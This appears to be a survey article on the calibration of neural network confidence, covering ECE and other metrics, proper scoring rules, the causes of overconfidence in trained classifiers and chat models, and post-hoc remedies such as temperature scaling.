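# Calibration of neural network confidence and its relation to generation quality in chat models

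## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is how closely the confidence assigned to a set of predictions matches the share of those predictions that turn out to be correct. When a well-calibrated weather service forecasts an 80% chance of rain, it rains about 80% of the time. Meteorologists developed much of the theory in the decades after 1950, and machine learning researchers adopted it when their programs began to assign probabilities to answers.

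Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1 that a model, or a method applied to the model, attaches to an answer as its chance of being correct. The number is useful to the extent that people can take it at face value, a property called calibration. A doctor who reads "0.95" beside a diagnosis may skip a second test that "0.6" would have prompted, and if such diagnoses are correct only 70% of the time, the doctor skips it too often. Neural networks are often overconfident in this way. One might also want confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is called discrimination. A model can have either property without the other.

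### From logits to probabilities

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, for instance a photograph to "cat", "dog" or "horse". A neural network built for this job ends in a layer that produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. They can take any value, positive or negative, and only the differences between them matter. The softmax function turns K logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

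pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential in softmax makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, and researchers usually take that probability as its confidence, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) does. Softmax guarantees only that the outputs have the form of probabilities. Whether 67% of the photographs that receive a 0.67 for "cat" show cats depends on training.

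A language model is a classifier of the same kind whose classes are tokens, the words and pieces of words in a large fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a logit for every token, and softmax turns these logits into a probability for each token coming next. To produce text, the program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the chance that the model would write exactly those words. This differs from the chance that the answer is true, since a model may spread its probability over many wordings of the same correct fact.

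Before drawing from the distribution, chat programs often reshape it by dividing all the logits by a number T, the sampling temperature. With the three logits above, T = 0.5 raises the leading probability from 0.67 to 0.87, and T = 2 lowers it to 0.51. Raising the temperature makes the text more varied and less predictable.

### How a base model becomes a chat model

Developers first train a language model solely to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two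 sentences, giving Bush's name and the dates of his terms.

That further training is called post-training. It usually has several stages and produces a chat model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on example dialogues so that the model learns the question-and-answer format. They then train the model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to score the preferred response higher, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but adjusts the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer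 to a math problem is right.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning score the model on the probability it gave to each actual next token, while reinforcement learning rewards finished responses regardless of how accurate the probabilities behind them were.

### The definition of calibration

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as follows. Let Ŷ be the model's answer, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. Then, for every p between 0 and 1,

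P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p is correct. For example, we expect 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 to be correct. No real model meets this condition exactly, and no finite test could confirm it if one did. Confidence varies continuously, so a test set may contain only one answer with confidence 0.8137, or none.

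This definition concerns only the model's leading answer. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) describes a diagnostic system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumor, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The doctor needs the 10% to be accurate as much as the 50%. Stricter definitions therefore require every class probability to match the frequency of its class. The leading-answer definition is the natural one for a chat model that gives one answer to a question.

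### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into confidence bins, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. For each bin they compute the average confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence.

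Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, supply a recent example. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and state a probability of success for each. The model then tried to solve them. Thirteen problems dropped out, because they already had solutions or had faulty statements. The other 87 came out like this:

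| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated probability | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

All five points lie far below the diagonal. The last one is based on a single problem, but the diagram does not show this because reliability diagrams usually omit the number of answers in each bin.

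The expected calibration error, or ECE, compresses such a diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 55% are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Both bins err on the side of overconfidence, so the same figure falls out of the overall averages: mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.67. The shortcut works for the mathematics problems too. Mean stated probability was 0.617, the success rate was 0.103, and the ECE was 0.513. It fails once some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, because the ECE adds up gaps in both directions.

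Some researchers prefer the root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √( Σₘ (nₘ / n) · (accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ)² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so on the same bins this figure is never below the ECE. In the worked example it is 0.12.

### Log loss and the Brier score

Two older measures score each prediction separately, without bins. If an answer has confidence q, and y is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the Brier score is (q − y)². The log loss is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer has a Brier score of 0.01 and a log loss of 0.11, while a wrong answer has a Brier score of 0.81 and a log loss of 2.30. At 0.999, a wrong answer has a Brier score of almost 1, the maximum, and a log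 loss of 6.9, but log loss has no upper limit. For a classifier with many classes, log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, and the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors over all classes.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. They are also strictly proper, because no other report does equally well. Under a proper rule, in the phrase of *Proper local scoring rules* (2011), "honesty is the best policy". The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

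p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when q = p. For log loss, the expected score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is negative when q < p and positive when q > p, so the expected score is again lowest at q = p.

Some sensible-looking measures lack this property, such as the plain distance between q and y. If the true chance is 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30, so this rule would train forecasters to exaggerate. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts that Glenn Brier had this danger in mind when he proposed his score in 1950 and remarked that nobody could "game" it.

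Properness also matters for training, because most classifiers and all base language models are trained to minimize log loss. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that a model at the minimum of a proper loss would be perfectly calibrated, given unlimited data. Real training has limited data and imperfect models, so it doesn't guarantee perfect calibration.

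A proper score covers more than calibration. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, reviews a decomposition with a long history in weather forecasting:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The Brier score of a set of answers equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error. Discrimination measures how far the accuracy in each confidence group departs from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always reporting the overall accuracy, and it depends only on that accuracy. In the example with 60 and 40 answers, the Brier score is 0.0145 − 0.0096 + 0.2211 = 0.226. If the model had reported 0.75 and 0.55 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, miscalibration would be zero and the score would fall to 0.2115. Most of the score would remain because the model still gets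 a third of its answers wrong and its confidence only weakly separates them from the correct ones.

### Discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidences give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all doesn't change it. In the worked example, it is 0.61 both before and after the confidences are corrected to 0.75 and 0.55.

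Calibration and discrimination can diverge widely, as two hypothetical models that are each right 70% of the time illustrate. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer. Its ECE is 0 because 70% of those answers are right, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie, so its confidence can't help a user decide which answers to check. Model B assigns 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, which is very poor. A user who took the 0.8 literally would accept answers that are always false.

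Model B is nevertheless the better starting point. Someone who has seen its record can read 0.9 as "right" and 0.8 as "wrong" and make no mistakes from then on. Relabeling Model A's confidence can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence.

ChatGPT's forecasts about mathematics problems show a milder form of Model B's pattern. Their AUROC was 0.714, but their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would have received. Khaitan and colleagues note that the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 0.75, and 5 of the other 70. The forecasts were therefore useful for choosing which problems to try first, but unreliable as probabilities. The model solved only nine problems, five of which fell in two linked groups, so the true AUROC could be considerably higher or lower.

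Correcting an image classifier's probabilities can improve calibration while making its predictions worse overall. Earlier researchers compared several correction methods by calibration error alone and ranked one of them first. That method replaces each class probability with the frequency observed among similar predictions, without making the probabilities sum to 1. Resin re-examined it on seven networks and CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes. On average, it cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score by more than nine tenths. It also lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3% and more than doubled the overall Brier score, because the loss of discrimination outweighed the gain in calibration.

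Calibration error also does not measure how often a model is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the two extremes. A model that always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if it is always wrong and 100% if it is always right.

### What an ECE figure depends on

The true gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the model and the population of questions. The ECE estimates this gap, but the estimate also varies with choices unrelated to the model.

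One of these is the choice of bins. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six chat models to answer questions and state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ECE computed from the same answers and stated confidences was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. It dropped to 0.051 when they replaced the 10 equal-width bins with 10 that each held the same number of answers. The ECE varied this much because the models used so little of the scale. For each model, the three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of all responses. With so many answers at exactly 90, 95 or 100, a small shift in a bin's edge can move hundreds of them into a different bin.

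Wide bins can also hide errors. Model B has an ECE of 0.31 if 0.8 and 0.9 fall in different bins. If they share a bin, the average confidence is 0.87 and the accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE drops to 0.17 because the model's underconfidence about right answers cancels part of its overconfidence about wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the binned error is never higher than the true error. They also showed that for any set of bins there is a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. The effect is smaller in real networks. For an image classifier with probabilities already adjusted by a standard correction, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

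Narrow bins bring the opposite problem, since each holds few answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 0.8 confidence, eight should be right, but often seven or nine will be, and the ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. The average gap in a bin like this is about 0.10, compared with about 0.01 for a bin of 1,000 answers. Chance therefore raises the estimate, and it does so most when there is no real calibration error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times, with 200 answers in each run and the usual 15 bins of equal width. The ECE consistently indicated a large calibration error. Bins with equal numbers of answers reduced the bias. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), which studies a squared version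 of the measure, the bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins stays small relative to the number of answers.

The two biases have opposite signs, so a published ECE may be too high or too low, and comparisons between models can be wrong. Minderer and colleagues found that the chance error is smaller for more accurate models, so a large number of bins favors them. In one family of image classifiers, the more accurate networks looked either better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones, depending only on the number of bins. The researchers recommend looking at accuracy and calibration together, and checking conclusions against log loss and the Brier score, which need no bins.

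Measured calibration depends on the questions, even with more data and better bins. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, stress that calibration is a property of a model and a set of questions together, and that a model with no calibration error on the whole set may have a large one on any part of it. Suppose that half of Model A's questions are about history, where it is right 90% of the time, and half are about chemistry, where it is right 50% of the time. Its constant confidence of 0.7 gives zero calibration error on the whole set, but is 0.2 too low for history and 0.2 too high for chemistry.

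The way people select questions can have the same effect. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, and discarded candidates that leading models of the time could answer. They then asked eight models to answer the questions and state their confidence. The models were right between 2.7% and 13.4% of the time, with root-mean-square calibration errors from 73% to 89%, so they were severely overconfident on these questions. But even a model that is well calibrated on ordinary exam questions would look overconfident here, because the filter removes many of the questions on which high confidence was justified. The reported errors do not separate this effect from the models' own miscalibration.

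## Why trained classifiers become overconfident

A 2005 study found that the small neural networks of the time usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues, who cite that study, reported in 2017 that newer networks were no longer well calibrated. They trained an older and a newer network on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, misclassified 44.9% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet misclassified 27.8%, but its ECE was 16.53% because its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Across 19 pairings of a network with a dataset, including classifiers of news articles and movie reviews, the ECE was typically between 4% and 10%.

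### How log loss raises confidence

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its logits, to lower the average log loss on a fixed set of labeled examples, usually over many passes through the set, called epochs. The network classifies a training example correctly when the true class has the largest logit, but the log loss on that example stays above zero because softmax cannot produce a probability of exactly 1 from finite logits. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can therefore still lower its loss by enlarging its logits. This raises its confidence in all its answers, including wrong answers on new data.

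Two classes are enough to show the effect. Suppose that on every training example the true class has a logit of 2 and the other class a logit of 0. On new examples the logits are also 2 and 0, but the larger one belongs to the wrong class 20% of the time. Multiplying all the logits by 2 or 4 changes none of the answers:

| Logits multiplied by | Confidence | Training log loss | Test log loss | Test accuracy | Test ECE |
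|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.527 | 80% | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.818 | 80% | 0.182 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.600 | 80% | 0.200 |

The training loss falls almost to zero while the test loss triples. The best gap between the logits on the test examples would be 1.39, which gives a confidence of 0.8. The training loss does not reflect this, because the network makes no mistakes on the training set. Its calibration there even improves, since accuracy is 100% and confidence approaches 100%.

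A short proof covers any number of classes. It appears in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), a paper on grokking, the late jump in test accuracy that some networks show long after they have fitted their training data. The log loss of one example is

ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−gⱼ))

where gⱼ is the true class's logit minus the logit of another class j. If the network classifies every training example correctly, all these gaps are positive. Multiplying the logits by any number above 1 widens every gap, so every term in the sum shrinks and the loss falls. Training does take this route in practice. In the tasks that *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) examined, once training accuracy had reached 100%, the weight updates mainly scaled up the logits and left the network's decisions alone.

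### Overfitting the loss without overfitting the error

A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training set while getting worse on new data. Guo and colleagues found that a network can overfit in log loss without overfitting in accuracy. They tracked a 110-layer ResNet through about 500 epochs of training on CIFAR-100, and at epoch 250 they cut the learning rate, which scales each weight update, to a tenth. Test error and test log loss both dropped at once. Log loss then rose while error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They interpreted this as the network trading accurate probabilities for higher classification accuracy.

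*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) examines which test images produce the rise. The researchers trained a 50-layer ResNet for 350 epochs on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with 10 classes, and tracked correctly and incorrectly classified images separately. Average test log loss rose after epoch 150 entirely because of the misclassified images, while loss on the correctly classified ones kept falling. The network was becoming more confident in both groups, as in the table above. When the researchers trained with focal loss instead of log loss, which reduces the influence of examples the network already classifies confidently, test log loss stayed low and the weights of the last layer ended up smaller than under ordinary training. Because this experiment changed the suspected cause, it is better evidence for the mechanism than the training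 curve alone.

Scaling the logits changes no answers, so it cannot explain why the error kept falling. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains a simpler case, a linear classifier whose training examples a flat boundary can separate perfectly. As training continues, the weight vector's length grows without limit, roughly with the logarithm of training time. The vector's direction also shifts, very slowly, toward the one that gives the boundary the widest margin around the training examples. The better direction reduces mistakes on new data, but the extra length increases the loss on the remaining mistakes. If the final boundary misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually keeps rising. Deep networks aren't linear, but Guo and colleagues' curve has the same shape.

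*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the validation loss into calibration error and refinement error, the loss that would remain after recalibrating the probabilities as well as possible. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their minima at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest total loss minimized neither. Early stopping is therefore an imperfect fix for overconfidence. When Mukhoti and colleagues picked the epoch with the best validation ECE for a network trained on log loss, its test ECE improved but its test error was significantly higher.

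### Calibration on the training set and on new data

If the mechanism is right, networks should be well calibrated on their training data, and *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) found that they often are. In its experiments, the difference between calibration error on test data and on training data was no larger than the corresponding difference in ordinary error. A network that makes mistakes about equally often on both sets should then have a small test ECE. LeNet is probably an example. It is so small that it is unlikely to memorize CIFAR-100, so it keeps making mistakes during training, and each confident mistake adds heavily to the loss. By contrast, a network that trains forever on data it has memorized ends up with a test ECE equal to its test error, which is 0.200 in the last row of the table.

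Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and measured ECE throughout. Training-set ECE rose at first, peaked and then declined, so a network may become well calibrated on its training set only late in training. They also varied the optimizer, the algorithm that computes the weight updates. With the Muon optimizer, training ECE fell to nearly zero while test ECE stayed high. The researchers attribute this to the unusually large gaps Muon creates between the logit of the true class and the highest logit among the other classes. Once those gaps are extreme, the network is also very confident about test images near a decision boundary, where it makes many of its mistakes.

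### Size, normalization and weight decay

Guo and colleagues also varied the design of their networks on CIFAR-100. They made a ResNet deeper while keeping 64 filters in each layer, and made a 14-layer ResNet wider by adding filters. Both changes could reduce the error, but they raised the ECE substantially. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. The researchers also added batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers to make training faster and more stable, to a six-layer network. Accuracy improved slightly, but calibration worsened at both high and low learning rates.

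Their last experiment concerned weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers had been using less and less. Increasing it improved the 110-layer ResNet's calibration, even well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. A developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will therefore use too little of it for the best calibration. This result fits the mechanism, because a penalty on large weights opposes the growth of the logits. The effects of greater depth and width fit it too, since a larger network can reach perfect training accuracy sooner and then push the loss lower. The researchers had no precise explanation for the effect of batch normalization, and they wrote about the whole set of experiments that "we cannot claim causality". *h-calibration* (2025) still described the link between overconfidence and overfitting as "hypothesised or empirically observed".

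A classifier can be overconfident without excess capacity. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves this for logistic regression, a one-layer classifier for two classes, when the model has exactly the right form and the number of training examples n is much larger than the number of weights d. For large n and d and normally distributed inputs, the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n.

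Estimation error alone can make a trained classifier overconfident. With limited data, the fitted weights point in a slightly wrong direction, so inputs that receive the same prediction have different true probabilities. The average of those probabilities is closer to one half than the prediction. Regularization such as weight decay generally reduces the effect. The direction of the error depends on the function that turns scores into probabilities, and Bai and colleagues constructed one that produces underconfidence over part of the range.

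In logistic regression, the number of weights equals the number of input features, so the theorem cannot separate the effect of a bigger model from the effect of a harder problem. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, separated the two effects by adding parameters to a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer while holding the data constant. Without regularization, overconfidence peaked when the model had just enough parameters to fit every training label. At that point, predictions made with 75% confidence were right only half the time. Adding more parameters beyond that point improved calibration.

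When Clarté and colleagues tuned the regularization for the lowest error, their model was consistently overconfident, and tuning it for the lowest log loss gave better calibration. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' weight decay experiment. But calibration also improved as the model grew, which is the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found for depth and width. The model is much simpler than a real network, with random features and normally distributed inputs, so these results don't show what happens in a deep ResNet. They do show that adding parameters doesn't always make a classifier more overconfident.

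### Newer image classifiers

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues ran the largest test of the 2017 trend, comparing 180 image classifiers from 16 families, mainly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors. Two of these, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, do not use convolutions, the small sliding filters that ResNets rely on. A third, BiT, consists of ResNets, so convolutions do not necessarily make a network poorly calibrated.

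Within most model families, larger models still had a slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet images, but the difference was small next to the gain in accuracy. In one pair of Vision Transformers, the larger had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, while the smaller had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010. The researchers also simulated a user who can set aside uncertain predictions for a fixed penalty. In most scenarios, the more accurate model led to a lower total penalty despite its higher ECE.

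The effect of network size reversed under distribution shift, when test data differ from training data. Minderer and colleagues corrupted the photographs with blur, pixelation and similar damage at five levels of severity. Calibration generally worsened as the damage increased, but more slowly in larger networks. In most model families, the larger networks were better calibrated on badly damaged pictures.

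Many of these networks were first trained on a large, general collection of images, a stage called pretraining. The size of this collection made little difference to calibration. A small BiT network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 or 0.0185, respectively, after a standard correction for average over- or underconfidence. Longer pretraining reduced a larger BiT network's error from 23.2% to 17.6% but made its calibration somewhat worse, raising its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. Minderer and colleagues suggested that architecture was a major cause of the differences between families, since neither network size nor pretraining accounted for them.

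*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) complicates both accounts. It tested three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and found all three underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than a Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). Hekler and colleagues see a new trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but the evidence for it is weak because the six networks compared differ in architecture, pretraining data and training method all at once. The underconfidence itself is clear, and it is the opposite of the 2017 finding.

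On a second ImageNet test set, collected later by the same procedure, the ECE of the three newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of three older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The improvement is partly accidental, because distribution shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which cancels some of the existing error in an underconfident network. Minderer and colleagues had observed the same effect in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their study trained with label smoothing. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the true class below 1. With two classes and a target of 0.9, the loss is lowest at a logit gap of 2.2 and rises if the gap widens further. Training therefore no longer pushes confidence up without limit, and the network can end up less confident than its accuracy warrants.

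Hekler and colleagues found evidence against the explanation by architecture when they tested networks on medical images. They took four networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. The convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers on all four tasks, although the Vision Transformer had been better calibrated than ConvNeXt on ImageNet. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, ECE rose with the error in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Because the same architectures had behaved differently on ImageNet, they attribute the robustness seen there to training, particularly to extensive pretraining on similar pictures. They did not run controlled experiments to separate the effect of pretraining from that of regularization and other parts of the training method.

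The number of passes through the data may matter more than the size of the network. Berta and colleagues note that models trained in a single pass over a very large dataset are often well calibrated, but that miscalibration remains common after many passes over a smaller one, including in fine-tuning. This fits the mechanism, because in a single pass every example is new, so the network makes mistakes in training about as often as it would on other data of the same kind, and unjustified confidence raises the loss. Overconfidence thus follows from how a network is built and trained, and no general law ties it to size or accuracy. The 110-layer ResNet was overconfident, the more accurate ConvNeXt was underconfident, and some large Vision Transformers were nearly calibrated.

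## The classic remedies

Developers can correct a network's confidence after training, change the training itself, or average the predictions of several networks. Correction after training, or post-hoc calibration, usually takes the least computation. The developer keeps the network's weights fixed, runs it on labeled examples it did not train on, and fits a function that turns its outputs into better probabilities. The examples must be new to the network because its overconfidence hardly shows on examples it has memorized. Guo and colleagues note that developers can use the validation set they already use to choose settings. Post-hoc methods all assume that later data will resemble that set.

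### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

With two classes, the network gives a probability p that an example is positive. Histogram binning sorts the validation examples into bins by p and replaces every probability in bin m with the share of positives found there:

q = (positives in bin m) / (examples in bin m)

Suppose 200 validation examples received probabilities between 0.9 and 1, and 150 of them were positive. Histogram binning changes every later prediction in that range to 0.75, the share that were positive. Predictions of 0.91 and 0.99 become identical, so the ordering inside each bin is lost. Narrower bins keep more of the ordering but contain fewer examples, which makes each share less reliable.

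Isotonic regression learns its bins from the data. It fits the non-decreasing step function f that minimizes squared error on the validation set, Σᵢ (f(pᵢ) − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The usual algorithm starts with one step per example and merges neighboring steps whenever the one with the higher probability has a lower share of positives. Suppose five examples have probabilities 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third are out of order, so they merge, and the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The fitted probabilities can be too extreme at both ends. Here, a single negative example produces a probability of exactly 0, and if a later example with p = 0.5 is positive, its log loss is infinite. A larger validation set makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

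A third method, Bayesian binning into quantiles (BBQ), averages over many ways of drawing the bins, giving more weight to those that account better for the validation data.

With more than two classes, all three methods treat each class as its own yes-or-no problem, fit a separate function for it, and rescale the results to sum to 1. If the network gives a photograph 0.5 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", "dog" may score higher after the correction, because the two classes went through different functions. The correction can thus change the network's answers, usually for the worse.

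### Platt, vector and matrix scaling

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with only two adjustable numbers. It works on the logit z of a two-class network:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

Here a stretches or shrinks the logit and b shifts it. The developer chooses both to minimize log loss on the validation set. If a network gives a logit of 2 (a confidence of 0.88) to answers that are right 80% of the time, a = 0.69 and b = 0 lower the confidence to 0.80. Fitting two numbers takes little data, but the resulting curve is always S-shaped. If the network's errors in confidence follow another pattern, such as overconfidence around 0.7 and underconfidence around 0.9, no choice of a and b removes them all.

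Matrix scaling extends the idea to K classes by applying a linear transformation to the whole list of logits before softmax:

q = softmax(Wz + b)

W is a K × K matrix and b is a list of K numbers, so matrix scaling fits K² + K numbers. It can make corrections that no single-class curve can, such as lowering the score for "dog" whenever the logit for "wolf" is high. Vector scaling keeps only the diagonal of W, so each class gets its own scale and shift, and only 2K numbers are fitted. Both methods can change the predicted class. Guo and colleagues' results show that matrix scaling also needs far more validation data than developers usually have.

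### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T:

q = softmax(z / T)

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a temperature T, as in sampling, but fits T to labeled data to correct the model's confidence. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at T = 1, and 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at T = 2. Very high temperatures push the probabilities of all K classes toward 1/K.

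Temperature scaling never changes the chosen class. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, and softmax preserves that order because the exponential is increasing and every class has the same denominator. Accuracy therefore stays the same.

Guo and colleagues fit T by minimizing log loss on the validation set. They show that at the best T, the average logit of the true class equals the average of all the logits weighted by the corrected probabilities. In the two-class example from the section on overconfidence, the logits were 2 and 0, and the larger one belonged to the true class 80% of the time. The average true-class logit is therefore 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If q is the corrected probability of the class with the larger logit, the weighted average is 2q, so q must be 0.8, which requires T = 1.44. If training had inflated the logits to 8 and 0, the fit would give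 T = 5.77 and the same confidence of 0.8.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) choose T by a simpler rule in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*. They adjust T until the average confidence on the validation set equals the accuracy. Average confidence falls steadily as T rises, so only one value fits. On eight image classifiers, the two rules gave similar results. For one network on CIFAR-100, minimizing log loss gave T = 2.14 and cut the ECE from 19.9% to 5.3%, while matching average confidence to accuracy gave T = 2.28 and an ECE of 4.8%. The researchers also constructed artificial problems in which their rule was clearly better. Neither rule guarantees calibration at each confidence level, since one number cannot satisfy a separate condition for every level.

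Although T leaves each input's ranking of classes alone, it can change the ranking of inputs by confidence. Consider two inputs with three classes each:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 3, 2, −10 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

For the first input, two classes tie for second place behind the leading class. As T rises, both gain probability and the confidence falls toward one third. For the second input, one class is close behind the leader and the other has very little probability, so the confidence falls toward one half over this range. The model is therefore more confident on the first input at T = 1 but more confident on the second at T = 4. If the first answer is right and the second wrong, temperature scaling puts them in the wrong order and lowers the AUROC. This cannot happen with two classes, because confidence then depends only on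 the gap between the logits, and dividing by T keeps the gaps in order.

Reports differ on how much temperature scaling affects a network's ability to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) trained a network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and tested whether it was more confident about those classes than about unfamiliar ones from ImageNet. The AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.56 after temperature scaling. Mukhoti and colleagues ran similar tests on two networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the spread of the predicted probabilities instead of the highest one, and the AUROC rose or fell by less than 0.025. A developer who uses confidence to rank inputs should measure the AUROC again after temperature scaling.

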